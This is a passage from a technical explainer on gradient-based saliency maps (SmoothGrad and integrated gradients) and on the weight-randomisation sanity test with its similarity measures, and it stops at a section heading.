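Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, checked whether separately trained networks share the speckle. They trained two networks of the same design on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures and compared their maps for the same test pictures. The vanilla gradient maps had an average SSIM, a measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical images, of 0.163. Smoothing with 15% noise and 100 copies raised it to 0.227. The overlap between the two maps' 500 highest-scored pixels, measured as the number of shared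 pixels divided by the number in either set, doubled from 0.061 to 0.122. Smoothing integrated gradients had a similar effect.

Some of the rise in SSIM might occur because both maps are smoother, but the results suggest that much of what SmoothGrad removes is peculiar to one trained network. Ye and Farnia recommend staying close to the original gradient when looking for the cause of a particular network's mistake, and smoothing more when using networks to learn about the subject of the pictures. They also prove an upper limit on the distance between the smoothed and original maps, which grows in proportion to the noise level. They leave the effect of the noise level on SmoothGrad's results in randomisation tests to future work.

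### Cost, unusual inputs and missing completeness

SmoothGrad with 50 copies takes 50 backward passes instead of one. Applying it to integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 2,500. This is manageable for a few pictures but slow for a large data set or for tests that recompute the maps after every change to the weights.

The noisy copies may also be unlike any of the network's training data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that noise pushes some values outside the valid range. For example, a completely black pixel becomes darker than black in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* treats such samples as a source of extra noise in the map, measures its share at up to 12.62%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it.

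Even copies within the valid range are far from the original picture, because noise of 15% slightly changes nearly every value. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the straight-line distance from the original to a typical copy is the same as if about 3,400 values had been switched from one end of the range to the other. People can easily recognise the object through such noise, but a network trained only on clean photographs might respond differently, and SmoothGrad would include those responses in its average.

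SmoothGrad lacks completeness, meaning that its scores do not have to sum to the change in the output between a baseline and the picture. In the two-pixel example, the black image has a logit of 0 with either set of weights below. When both weights are 1, the scores of 0.16 and 0.84 happen to add up to the picture's logit of 1. With weights of 3 and 1, the scores add up to 1.32, while the picture's logit is 3. SmoothGrad scores are average rates of change, so they cannot divide the output among the pixels.

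## Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over a series of images that lead from a baseline image to the actual one. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's values in the actual image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method in 2017 so that a pixel whose effect has saturated would still get credit for it.

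### Definition and calculation

For a picture x and a baseline x′, the score of pixel i is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α sets the position on a straight line between the two images. At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, and at α = 1 it receives the picture. If the baseline is black, α = 0.3 gives the picture at 30% of its brightness. The partial derivative inside the integral is the ordinary gradient of f, taken at the mixed image, and the integral averages it over the line. The factor in front of the integral is the input multiplier. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote the definition for an output between 0 and 1, such as a class probability, but it works equally well for a logit.

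In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Each step requires one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation network.

In the two-pixel example, the images between the black baseline and the picture (2, 0) are (2α, 0). The bright pixel reaches the flat part of h at α = 0.5, so its average gradient is 0.5·w1, and multiplying by its difference of 2 from the baseline gives w1. The black pixel's gradient is w2 all along the line, but its difference from the baseline is zero, so its score is zero:

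IG(2, 0) = (w1, 0)

The vanilla gradient, which measures sensitivity, was (0, w2), the opposite ranking. IG measures how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the logit of this picture and the logit of a black image. The black pixel is the same in both images, so it contributes nothing. The two maps also depend on different weights, so randomising only w1 would change only the IG map, and randomising only w2 would change only the gradient.

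### Completeness and its proof

The IG scores in the example add up to w1, which is also f(2, 0) − f(0, 0). This property, completeness, holds for any baseline, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let g(α) be the logit at position α on the line:

g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′))

As α increases, each pixel changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

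By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the IG scores, so:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′)

The proof also shows why the formula contains the input multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which a pixel changes along the line, and without it the terms would not add up to the change in the logit.

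A ReLU network has kinks where the derivative does not exist, so the completeness theorem needs conditions on the network's output. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the output is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is not enough, because Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere. They proved completeness under two stronger conditions. There must be a limit on how steeply the output can change, which common networks satisfy, and the derivative must exist at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. The second condition fails for max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), because the whole line runs along the crease where x1 = x2, and IG is undefined.

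Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the output, so adding them up is meaningful. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, Sundararajan and colleagues calculated that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction and all other pairs −3%. The signs are informative too. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, they found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary.

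### Linear models and a misprinted formula

For a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w at every point on the line, so its average is also w. The map is then:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ

For a linear model with a black baseline, the integrated gradients map is the picture multiplied by the weights, pixel by pixel. If the weights are random, the map looks like a noisy version of the picture, as Adebayo and colleagues observed.

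However, they print the IG result as half this value, (x − x′)·w/2. The mistake comes from an extra α in the integral. Differentiating f(x′ + α(x − x′)) with respect to the original picture x gives αw by the chain rule, and α averages one half between 0 and 1. The definition of IG instead uses the gradient of f at the mixed image, which is w. The printed formula therefore violates completeness. Suppose the weights are (1, 1), the bias is zero, the picture is (2, 0) and the baseline is black. The output rises from 0 to 2. The correct map, (2, 0), accounts for the whole rise, but the printed formula gives (1, 0), which accounts for only half. The mistake does not affect their argument, since halving every score changes neither the appearance of a rescaled map nor the ranking of its pixels.

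### The other axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG mainly by its axioms, properties they thought any reasonable attribution method should have. One was Sensitivity(a), which the vanilla gradient violates under saturation. IG satisfies it because, if the picture differs from the baseline in only one pixel, the input multiplier gives every other pixel a score of zero, and by completeness the remaining pixel must receive the entire change in the output. A related axiom, Sensitivity(b) or "dummy", requires a score of zero for any pixel that never affects the output.

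The axiom of implementation invariance requires a method to give the same map for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, for example when two hidden units are swapped along with all their connections. IG, the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad use only the function's gradients, so such differences do not affect their maps. Some other methods pass scores back through the layers using finite differences instead of gradients. The chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences, so these methods can give different maps for equivalent networks. Because IG satisfies the axiom, new weights in a randomisation test can change its map only if they change the function the network computes.

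Linearity requires that the map of a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of their maps. Together with completeness and the dummy axiom, it is enough to derive the two-pixel map without any integral. The logit is a sum of two parts, w1·h(x1) and w2·h(x2), each of which depends on only one pixel. By linearity, one can score the parts separately and add the results. In each part, the dummy axiom gives the other pixel zero, and completeness gives the remaining pixel the whole change:

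IGᵢ = wᵢ × (h(xᵢ) − h(x′ᵢ))

Any method with these three properties must produce the same map here. Methods can differ only when pixels interact.

Symmetry preservation settles only some of those cases. If swapping two pixels never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the picture and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores. This does not settle the scores for the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line, x1 is always the smaller value, so IG gives it the whole output of 1 and gives x2 nothing. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages each one's effect on the output over every possible order. It gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective, but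 they also object to the Shapley value on practical grounds, because a picture with thousands of pixels has an astronomical number of possible orders.

### Whether IG is the only method with these properties

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed in their 2017 paper that IG is unique. They considered path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the picture, whether straight or curved. They claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness, and that only the straight path, which IG uses, also preserves symmetry. They noted, however, that methods that average over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all the axioms.

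The first claim relied on a theorem from economics about how to divide the cost of a project among its participants. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In the economic setting, costs never fall when participants demand more, and nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as a pixel brightens, and scores can be negative. They argue that "path methods" must be read as covering only paths on which no pixel reverses direction, and averages over such paths. On that reading the claim is false, because a path on which a pixel does reverse direction satisfies the same four axioms but can produce scores that no such average could. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no pixel get a negative score if the output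 never falls as pixels move from their baseline values towards their actual values.

The second claim failed because symmetry preservation applies only to pixels that match each other in both the picture and the baseline, so a path can bend whenever they do not. Lerma and Lucas constructed such a path, although they called it artificial and saw no reason to use it.

In later work, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that each of four sets of axioms does single out IG. One result considers only paths on which no pixel's value reverses direction. Among these, only the straight line both preserves symmetry and gives the same scores after a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another result makes no assumption about paths but requires proportionality, meaning that if the output depends only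 on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's score must be proportional to its size. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this axiom looks more sensible for dividing costs than for explaining networks, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best for every purpose. Sarpong and Commey likewise conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Even if one accepts all the axioms, the choice of baseline remains a large assumption for IG, because the axioms hold for every baseline.

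### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and also conveys a complete absence of signal. The first condition is not enough, because one could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, and an IG map with this baseline might reflect features of the microscope picture. A black image and an image of random noise both lack objects, but Sundararajan and colleagues thought that black might give cleaner maps.

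The main drawback of a black baseline is that every black pixel scores exactly zero, whatever the network's weights. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a killer whale, in which IG did not highlight the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives a score of zero to pixels of that colour. In the article's medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but if the baseline is also zero, IG gives it no importance in a prediction that the patient is at high risk.

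The article compares several alternative baselines. Using the valid image furthest from the picture ensures that no pixel matches its baseline value, but such an image contains a lot of information about the original and hardly represents absence. A blurred copy of the picture is a more intuitive way to remove information. However, it favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes under blurring and may get a low score. Random noise avoids favouring any one colour, but some of its pixels will match the picture by chance.

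Averaging the maps from many baselines reduces the effect of such chance matches. One version, expected gradients, draws the baselines from the training images. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that this method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. Completeness still holds in a modified form. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the averaged scores sum to the output at the picture minus the average output over the baselines.

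The formula for separate pixels makes it easy to try these options on the two-pixel picture (2, 0). Suppose brightness ranges from 0 to 2, so that white is (2, 2) and complete blurring gives (1, 1):

| Baseline | IG map at (2, 0) | Sum when both weights are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | (w1, 0) | 1 |
| White | (0, −w2) | −1 |
| Completely blurred | (0, −w2) | −1 |
| Average of black and white | (0.5·w1, −0.5·w2) | 0 |
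| Average over uniform noise | (0.25·w1, −0.75·w2) | −0.5 |

All five maps are correct, but each explains a different change. With the white baseline, IG attributes the drop in the logit from 2 to 1 to the dark pixel. The blurred baseline shows that a pixel can differ from the baseline and still score zero. The bright pixel rises from 1 to 2 on the path from that baseline to the input, but h is flat over that range, so this rise doesn't change the logit.

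Using noisy copies of the picture as baselines, with the noise centred on the picture, makes IG resemble SmoothGrad, because all the gradients are taken near the picture. But IG also multiplies the gradients by the difference between the picture and each copy, which can make the scores cancel out. For a linear model, these differences average to zero, so with enough copies every pixel scores zero. This is consistent with completeness, because the model's average output over the copies equals its output at the picture.

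### Completeness as a numerical check

The exact scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), so one can check whether the approximation used enough steps by comparing the sum of the computed scores with this value. A large gap means the approximation needs more steps.

In the two-pixel example with w1 = 1, ten steps of the original formula give the bright pixel a score of 0.8 instead of 1. Only four of the ten images fall where h still slopes, because the fifth lands exactly on the kink, where software normally treats the ReLU's derivative as zero. With 100 steps, the score is 0.98. Taking each gradient at the middle of its step instead of the end puts five of the ten images on the slope and gives exactly 1.

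Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) applied this check in *GeoXplain*, a tool for displaying attribution maps of weather models. They used Aurora, a model that forecasts the weather from global grids of variables such as temperature and humidity. Their baseline was a smoothed version of the current weather, and they took gradients at the midpoints of 64 steps. Across nine test cases, the gap ranged from 0.02% to 2.97%. For humidity over the Alps, the gap was about 1% or less. The largest gap came from a forecast at a single point, where the scores summed to 7.71 and the true difference was 7.94.

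These small gaps are good evidence that 64 steps were enough for those forecasts, but they don't show whether the smoothed baseline was a sensible choice. Errors in individual scores can also cancel in the total. The check must include every input that changes along the line. Aurora takes in the weather at two successive times, but the tool displays scores only for the later one, so the displayed scores need not add up to the total. Absolute values need not add up to the total either. For example, scores of 3 and −2 add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 5.

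A number of steps that is enough for a trained network may be too few after its weights are randomised. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised the weights of an Inception network and found that an error measure related to completeness rose sharply. They think the random weights probably made the network's output less smooth, so the gradients became noisier and the sum approximated the integral less well. They suggest using more steps or smoother activation functions.

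### With and without the input multiplier

Some researchers leave out the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and use only the average gradient along the line. Kokhlikyan and colleagues call the usual version "global" and the version without the multiplier "local". In the two-pixel example with a black baseline, the two maps are:

With the multiplier: (w1, 0)

Without the multiplier: (0.5·w1, w2)

The version without the multiplier measures the average sensitivity over all the images on the line. In some of these images the bright pixel is still below 1, so it gets a nonzero score, whereas its vanilla gradient is zero. But when both weights equal 1, the black pixel's score is twice the bright pixel's, and the two add up to 1.5 although the logit changes by only 1, so this version does not satisfy completeness.

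The multiplier contains no information about the model. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) describe it as a part of IG that stays the same when the weights are randomised, so it can make maps look alike in a randomisation test. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier to see how much of the visible structure comes from the picture.

### Unrealistic images along the path

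With a black baseline, many of the images on the line between baseline and input are much darker than ordinary photographs, and a noise baseline produces faded images covered in static. IG includes the network's gradients at all these images, even if the training data contained nothing similar.

The darkest images on the path can dominate an IG map. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, along the line from black to a photograph. The score of the correct class rose quickly at small values of α and then flattened, so most of the attribution came from very dim versions of the photograph. Including these versions lets IG avoid the saturation problem, but it also means that the map largely describes how the network responds to them.

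Noisy gradients along the line also leave speckle in the map. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) tries to reduce this speckle by changing the path. The straight line brightens all pixels together, whereas the guided path starts with the least important ones. In an example with a flower pot, the new map had less noise outside the pot. The guided path still runs from the baseline to the picture, so completeness holds, but the path now depends on the model.

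Averaging gradients along a line does not guarantee a stable map. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that if a network's gradient changes gradually from one picture to the next, its IG map does too. This guarantee does not apply to ReLU networks because their gradients jump, so a small change in the picture can sometimes change the map disproportionately.

### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

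A positive IG score is not a reliable sign that brightening the pixel would raise the logit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity.

If a model's only input is one pixel, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 2, completeness requires the pixel's score to be f(2) − f(0), whatever the model outputs in between. Three models could each output 0 at the baseline and 1 when the pixel is at 2. The first rises to 1 early and stays flat, the second rises steadily, and the third climbs to 2 and then falls back to 1. The pixel scores 1 in all three, even though making it slightly brighter would leave the first output unchanged, raise the second and, if the fall continues, lower the third.

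The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any behaviour near the picture and any score, some model has both. Suppose a user has a rule for guessing from the score which of two behaviours a model has. The rule's guaranteed success rates on models with the first behaviour and models with the second add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof assumes that the baseline value lies outside the range of changes in question and that the family of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do. The vanilla gradient, by contrast, can reliably distinguish a flat output from a changing one if the changes to the pixel are small enough.

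A guarantee over all possible models is a demanding standard, and trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard data sets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it changed much. IG was close to random guessing at predicting either result. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad could do better on simple tabular data, but on images they were also no better than guessing.

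None of this contradicts the completeness proof. IG still correctly divides up the change from the baseline, while the theorem is about small changes to the picture. To study those, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input directly and running the model many times.

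## How weights are randomised and maps compared

All three methods use the network's gradients, but their maps may still differ little from one network to another. An integrated gradients map, for example, also contains the picture, through the input multiplier. Adebayo and colleagues designed the parameter randomisation test to check whether a map depends on what the network learned.

### The procedure

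The test needs a trained network, a picture and a class. The tester copies the network and replaces some or all of the copy's weights with random numbers, leaving the architecture unchanged. The attribution method then produces one map for each network, using the same picture, class and settings, and a similarity measure turns the two maps into a single score. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write this last step as:

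q = ρ(e, ê)

Here e is the trained network's map, ê is the randomised network's map, and ρ is the similarity measure. Identical maps score 1, and unrelated maps should score close to 0.

Both maps have to be computed for the same class, because a random network will usually predict a different class from the original. If each map were computed for its own network's prediction, the maps could differ just because they described different logits. Sundararajan and Taly kept the original label for this kind of comparison.

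In the two-pixel example, suppose the weights again change from (1, 1) to (−0.5, 0.3). At the picture (2, 0), the maps are:

| Method | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | (0, 1) | (0, 0.3) |
| SmoothGrad, standard deviation 1 | (0.16, 0.84) | (−0.08, 0.25) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |

All three maps change, but a similarity measure may not detect it. The second pixel still ranks above the first in the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad maps. In the integrated gradients map, the ranking reverses, but only if the comparison keeps the minus sign.

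### What the test can rule out

Adebayo and colleagues based their tests on statistical randomisation tests, which compare a real experiment with an artificially randomised one. They point out that every attribution method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or data that leave its maps the same. A method is unsuitable for any task that requires its maps to respond to one of those changes.

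Debugging is the main example of a task that depends on the weights. A network's weights contain whatever it learned, including any fault, so a map that looks the same after random numbers replace all the weights cannot help a developer find the fault. The map might still reveal something about the architecture, so failing the test rules out the method only for tasks that depend on the weights.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. A program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and print the resulting numbers as a map. Its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, but they would not show which pixels mattered. Replacing all the weights is also a drastic change, and a method that responds to it may still miss smaller differences between networks. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, for example, the absolute scores barely distinguished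 networks that had learned to use the watermark from networks that had not.

Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical cut-off for calling two maps similar. Hedström and colleagues describe a common reading of the test in which a faster fall in similarity means a more faithful method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the score can only show whether randomisation affects a map and should not be used to rank the methods that pass. One of their reasons is that noise in a map can lower the score.

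### Which weights to replace

The simplest version, full randomisation, replaces every weight at once. It gives one score per picture but doesn't show which layers the map depends on.

Cascading randomisation replaces the weights with random values one layer at a time, starting at the output layer and moving down to the input. Layers already randomised stay random, so the last step gives a fully randomised network. At each step, the tester computes a new map and compares it with the original, then plots the scores as a curve.

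Independent randomisation replaces one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else. For a network with layers 1, 2 and 3, where 3 is the output layer, the two procedures randomise:

| Step | Cascading | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 3 and 2 | 2 |
| Third | 3, 2 and 1 | 1 |

A cascading score at layer 2 also reflects the random weights in layer 3, so it cannot isolate the effect of layer 2. Independent randomisation isolates that effect by changing only layer 2, although the result still depends on the trained layers around it.

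Adebayo and colleagues also ran the cascade in reverse, from input to output. Both directions end with a fully random network, but the intermediate networks are very different because the reverse cascade randomises the early layers first, while the top-down cascade leaves them trained until late in the test.

The test is only informative if randomisation changes what the network does, which can be checked by measuring accuracy after each step. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, the earlier workshop version of the study, Adebayo and colleagues recorded the accuracy of Inception v3 on 1,000 pictures after each step, starting from 97%. Hedström and colleagues tested two other ImageNet networks in both directions. Accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes, after they randomised just one layer. But a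 network that guesses at random may still contain many trained layers, so low accuracy does not mean that the whole network has changed.

### Where the random values come from

Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights of their small convolutional network from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve without its extreme values, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. They repeated the randomisation with a uniform distribution, in which all values within a range are equally likely, and got the same results. In Inception v3 they also randomised the biases and the variables of batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values passing between layers.

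Later researchers have used other schemes. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used Xavier initialisation, which adjusts the spread of the weights to the size of the layer, and suggested that the choice of randomisation technique matters. Binder and colleagues used He initialisation, which sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs to each unit. This keeps signals in a ReLU network at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. For a layer with 2,500 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.028, and using 0.01 instead would shrink the signals to roughly a third of that strength. The choice can therefore change the overall size of the scores in a map, which is one reason to rescale maps before comparing them.

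Wang and colleagues mention the option of shuffling a layer's trained weights instead. Shuffling destroys their arrangement but keeps the same set of values, so a change in the map cannot come from the new weights being larger or smaller overall.

### The networks and pictures

Inception v3 was the largest network in the main experiments. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring for 93.9% of ImageNet test pictures. Its layers form blocks that combine filters of several sizes. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network block by block, in 17 steps.

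They also trained two kinds of small network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. One was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and an output layer of ten. It classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly. The other had only fully connected layers and classified 98.7% correctly. Both networks have few enough layers to randomise each one individually.

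A single picture could give an unrepresentative score, so the workshop version averaged the scores of 200 pictures at each step. The ImageNet pictures came from ten varied classes, including banjos and scuba divers. The plots showed a band of one standard deviation around each average to indicate how much scores differed between pictures.

Computing vanilla gradients for 200 pictures on the original network and after each of 17 randomisation steps takes 3,600 backward passes. SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of each picture and integrated gradients with 50 integration steps each take 180,000.

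### Rank correlation

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps mainly by Spearman rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order. They chose it for the workshop version because they considered the ranking of the parts of a picture to be the most useful information in a map. The calculation sorts the scores in each map, gives every pixel a rank, and takes the difference d between each pixel's two ranks. For n pixels without ties:

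ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The Spearman rank correlation is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. Pixels with equal scores share an average rank, and the calculation then uses the ordinary correlation between the ranks instead of the shortcut formula for untied ranks.

The signed version ranks the scores as they are, from the most negative to the most positive. The absolute version first removes the minus signs. Suppose a trained network gives four pixels the scores (4, 3, −2, −1), and randomisation reverses every sign:

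| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained map | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Randomised map | −4 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Signed ranks, trained | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Signed ranks, randomised | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Absolute ranks, both maps | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The signed ranks differ by 3, 1, −3 and −1, and the squares of these differences add up to 20. The signed correlation is therefore 1 − 120/60 = −1. The absolute ranks are the same in both maps, so the absolute correlation is 1.

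Random weights are more likely to scramble the signs than to reverse all of them. If only the second and third pixels change sign, the randomised map is (4, −3, 2, −1) and the signed correlation is 0.2. The signed correlation averages zero over all 16 combinations of signs, because reversing every sign in a combination also reverses the sign of its correlation. The absolute correlation is 1 for all 16. The two versions can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same method, and the appropriate choice depends on whether the user needs the information in the signs.

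Neither version depends on how far apart the scores are. Changing the first score from 4 to 4,000 would leave all the ranks the same. Every pixel also counts equally, so thousands of background pixels with scores close to zero can outweigh the few that stand out to a viewer. The position of the pixels doesn't matter either, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would not change the correlation.

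Researchers still use the absolute rank correlation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a transformer-based image classifier layer by layer and computed it. The paper also computed the absolute Pearson correlation, which uses the scores instead of their ranks, and found greater similarity with it.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two maps. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) describes it as a measure of picture quality that combines comparisons of brightness, contrast and structure. With the usual constants, the formula for a patch of maps A and B, as Binder and colleagues give it, is:

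SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The first factor compares the average scores in the patch, μ_A and μ_B. In the second, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, which measure how much each map's scores vary within the patch. The covariance, σ_AB, is positive if the two maps tend to rise and fall at the same pixels. As *DSSIM* (2022) explains, the SSIM of a whole picture is the average of the SSIMs of patches centred on each pixel. Adebayo and colleagues used patches of 5 by 5 pixels. Unlike rank correlation, SSIM depends on which pixels are neighbours.

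The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. They are usually (0.01L)² and (0.03L)², where L is the range of possible values. For maps between −1 and 1, L is 2, so C₁ is 0.0004 and C₂ is 0.0036. The constants have a large effect where a map is nearly blank. If two unrelated patches average zero, their SSIM is below 0.01 when their standard deviations are 0.5, but about 0.95 when their standard deviations are 0.01. Two maps can therefore have a high SSIM because both are mostly close to zero.

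SSIM is not a reliable test of signs, even when it is computed without taking absolute values, as Adebayo and colleagues did. If a patch has an average score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, reversing all its signs makes both factors in the formula negative. Their product is about 0.91, which counts as high similarity. If the patch had the same standard deviation but averaged zero, only the second factor would be negative, and the SSIM would be about −0.91.

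### Histograms of gradients

The last measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) to compare the directions of the edges in the two maps. These gradients are differences in value between neighbouring pixels of the map, not the network's derivatives. According to scikit-image's *Histogram of Oriented Gradients*, the guide to the software that Adebayo and colleagues used, the program measures the strength and direction of the change in value at each pixel, divides the map into square cells, and counts the directions in each cell, giving more weight to stronger changes. It then adjusts the counts for local contrast and joins them into one list. Adebayo and colleagues used cells of 16 by 16 pixels and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two maps' lists.

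This measure can give a high score when two maps contain similar outlines, even if the individual pixel scores differ. The counts do not record where in a cell an edge lies, so moving an edge slightly within its cell has little effect.

Reversing the sign of every pixel does not change the score. The reversal turns each change from dark to light into a change from light to dark, which rotates its direction by 180 degrees, and the copy of scikit-image's code on GitVerse treats directions 180 degrees apart as the same. If only some pixels changed sign, new edges could appear between them and their neighbours, and the score could fall.

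Adebayo and colleagues applied SSIM and HOG only to the ImageNet maps because they considered these measures better suited to natural images than to the somewhat artificial structure of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Signed rank correlation is thus the only one of their four measures that always gives a low score when every sign reverses.

### Calibration against random maps

To find out what scores unrelated maps would get, Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps for 50 ImageNet pictures with random maps, and random maps with each other. The average scores were:

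| Maps compared | Signed Spearman | Absolute Spearman | HOG correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient and Gaussian noise | −0.0005 | 0.0003 | −0.0016 | 0.0003 |
| Integrated gradients and Gaussian noise | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0048 | 0.0002 |
| Two maps of Gaussian noise | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | −0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| Two maps of uniform noise | 0.0002 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.0008 |

All the scores are close to zero except the HOG correlation between two maps of uniform noise, which is 0.078. An absolute correlation of 0.4, for example, would be far above what pure noise produces.

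But noise is a weak comparison, because it contains no trace of the picture. The two maps in a randomisation test come from the same picture and the same architecture, and with integrated gradients they also share the input multiplier. These shared factors may make the maps similar even if all the weights are random. Calibrating against noise shows that a high score is not a coincidence, but it doesn't show why the maps are similar.

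### Scaling the maps

Randomising the weights can make all the scores in a map much larger or smaller, so researchers usually rescale maps before comparing them. Multiplying a whole map by a positive number doesn't change rank correlation, but it can change SSIM considerably because the constants in the SSIM formula stay fixed.

According to Binder and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value. In the two-pixel example, the vanilla gradient maps (0, 1) and (0, 0.3) both become (0, 1). The integrated gradients maps (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0) become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which differ only in sign. After this scaling, integrated gradients scores no longer satisfy completeness. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that it would not affect how people perceive the maps.

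Binder and colleagues object that the largest value in a map is an unstable basis for comparison, because it comes from a single pixel. They propose dividing by the square root of the second moment, which is the average of the squared scores:

scaled eᵢ = eᵢ / √((1/n) Σⱼ eⱼ²)

Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels, of which 9,999 have scores of 1 or −1 and one has a score of 10. If that score rises to 20, dividing by the maximum halves the scaled scores of the other pixels, from 0.1 to 0.05 in size. Dividing by the square root of the second moment lowers them by only about 1.5%.

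The second moment measures distances from zero, while the more familiar standard deviation measures them from the map's average score. Binder and colleagues point out that this average has no particular meaning in an attribution map, whereas zero means that a pixel made no contribution.

Hedström and colleagues adopted this scaling for their SSIM comparisons. They took absolute values only for methods where they thought the sign did not indicate importance, which included SmoothGrad but not integrated gradients. The scaled scores have no fixed limits, so dividing by the maximum is still more practical for displaying maps.

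## What happens to the maps when weights are randomised

When Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random values in 2018, vanilla gradient maps changed, while guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. Integrated gradients maps still showed the object's outline, but the signs of their scores no longer matched the original ones. In 2026, several studies repeated parts of the test on other networks and reported numbers missing from the original study's text, especially for SmoothGrad.

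### The results from 2018

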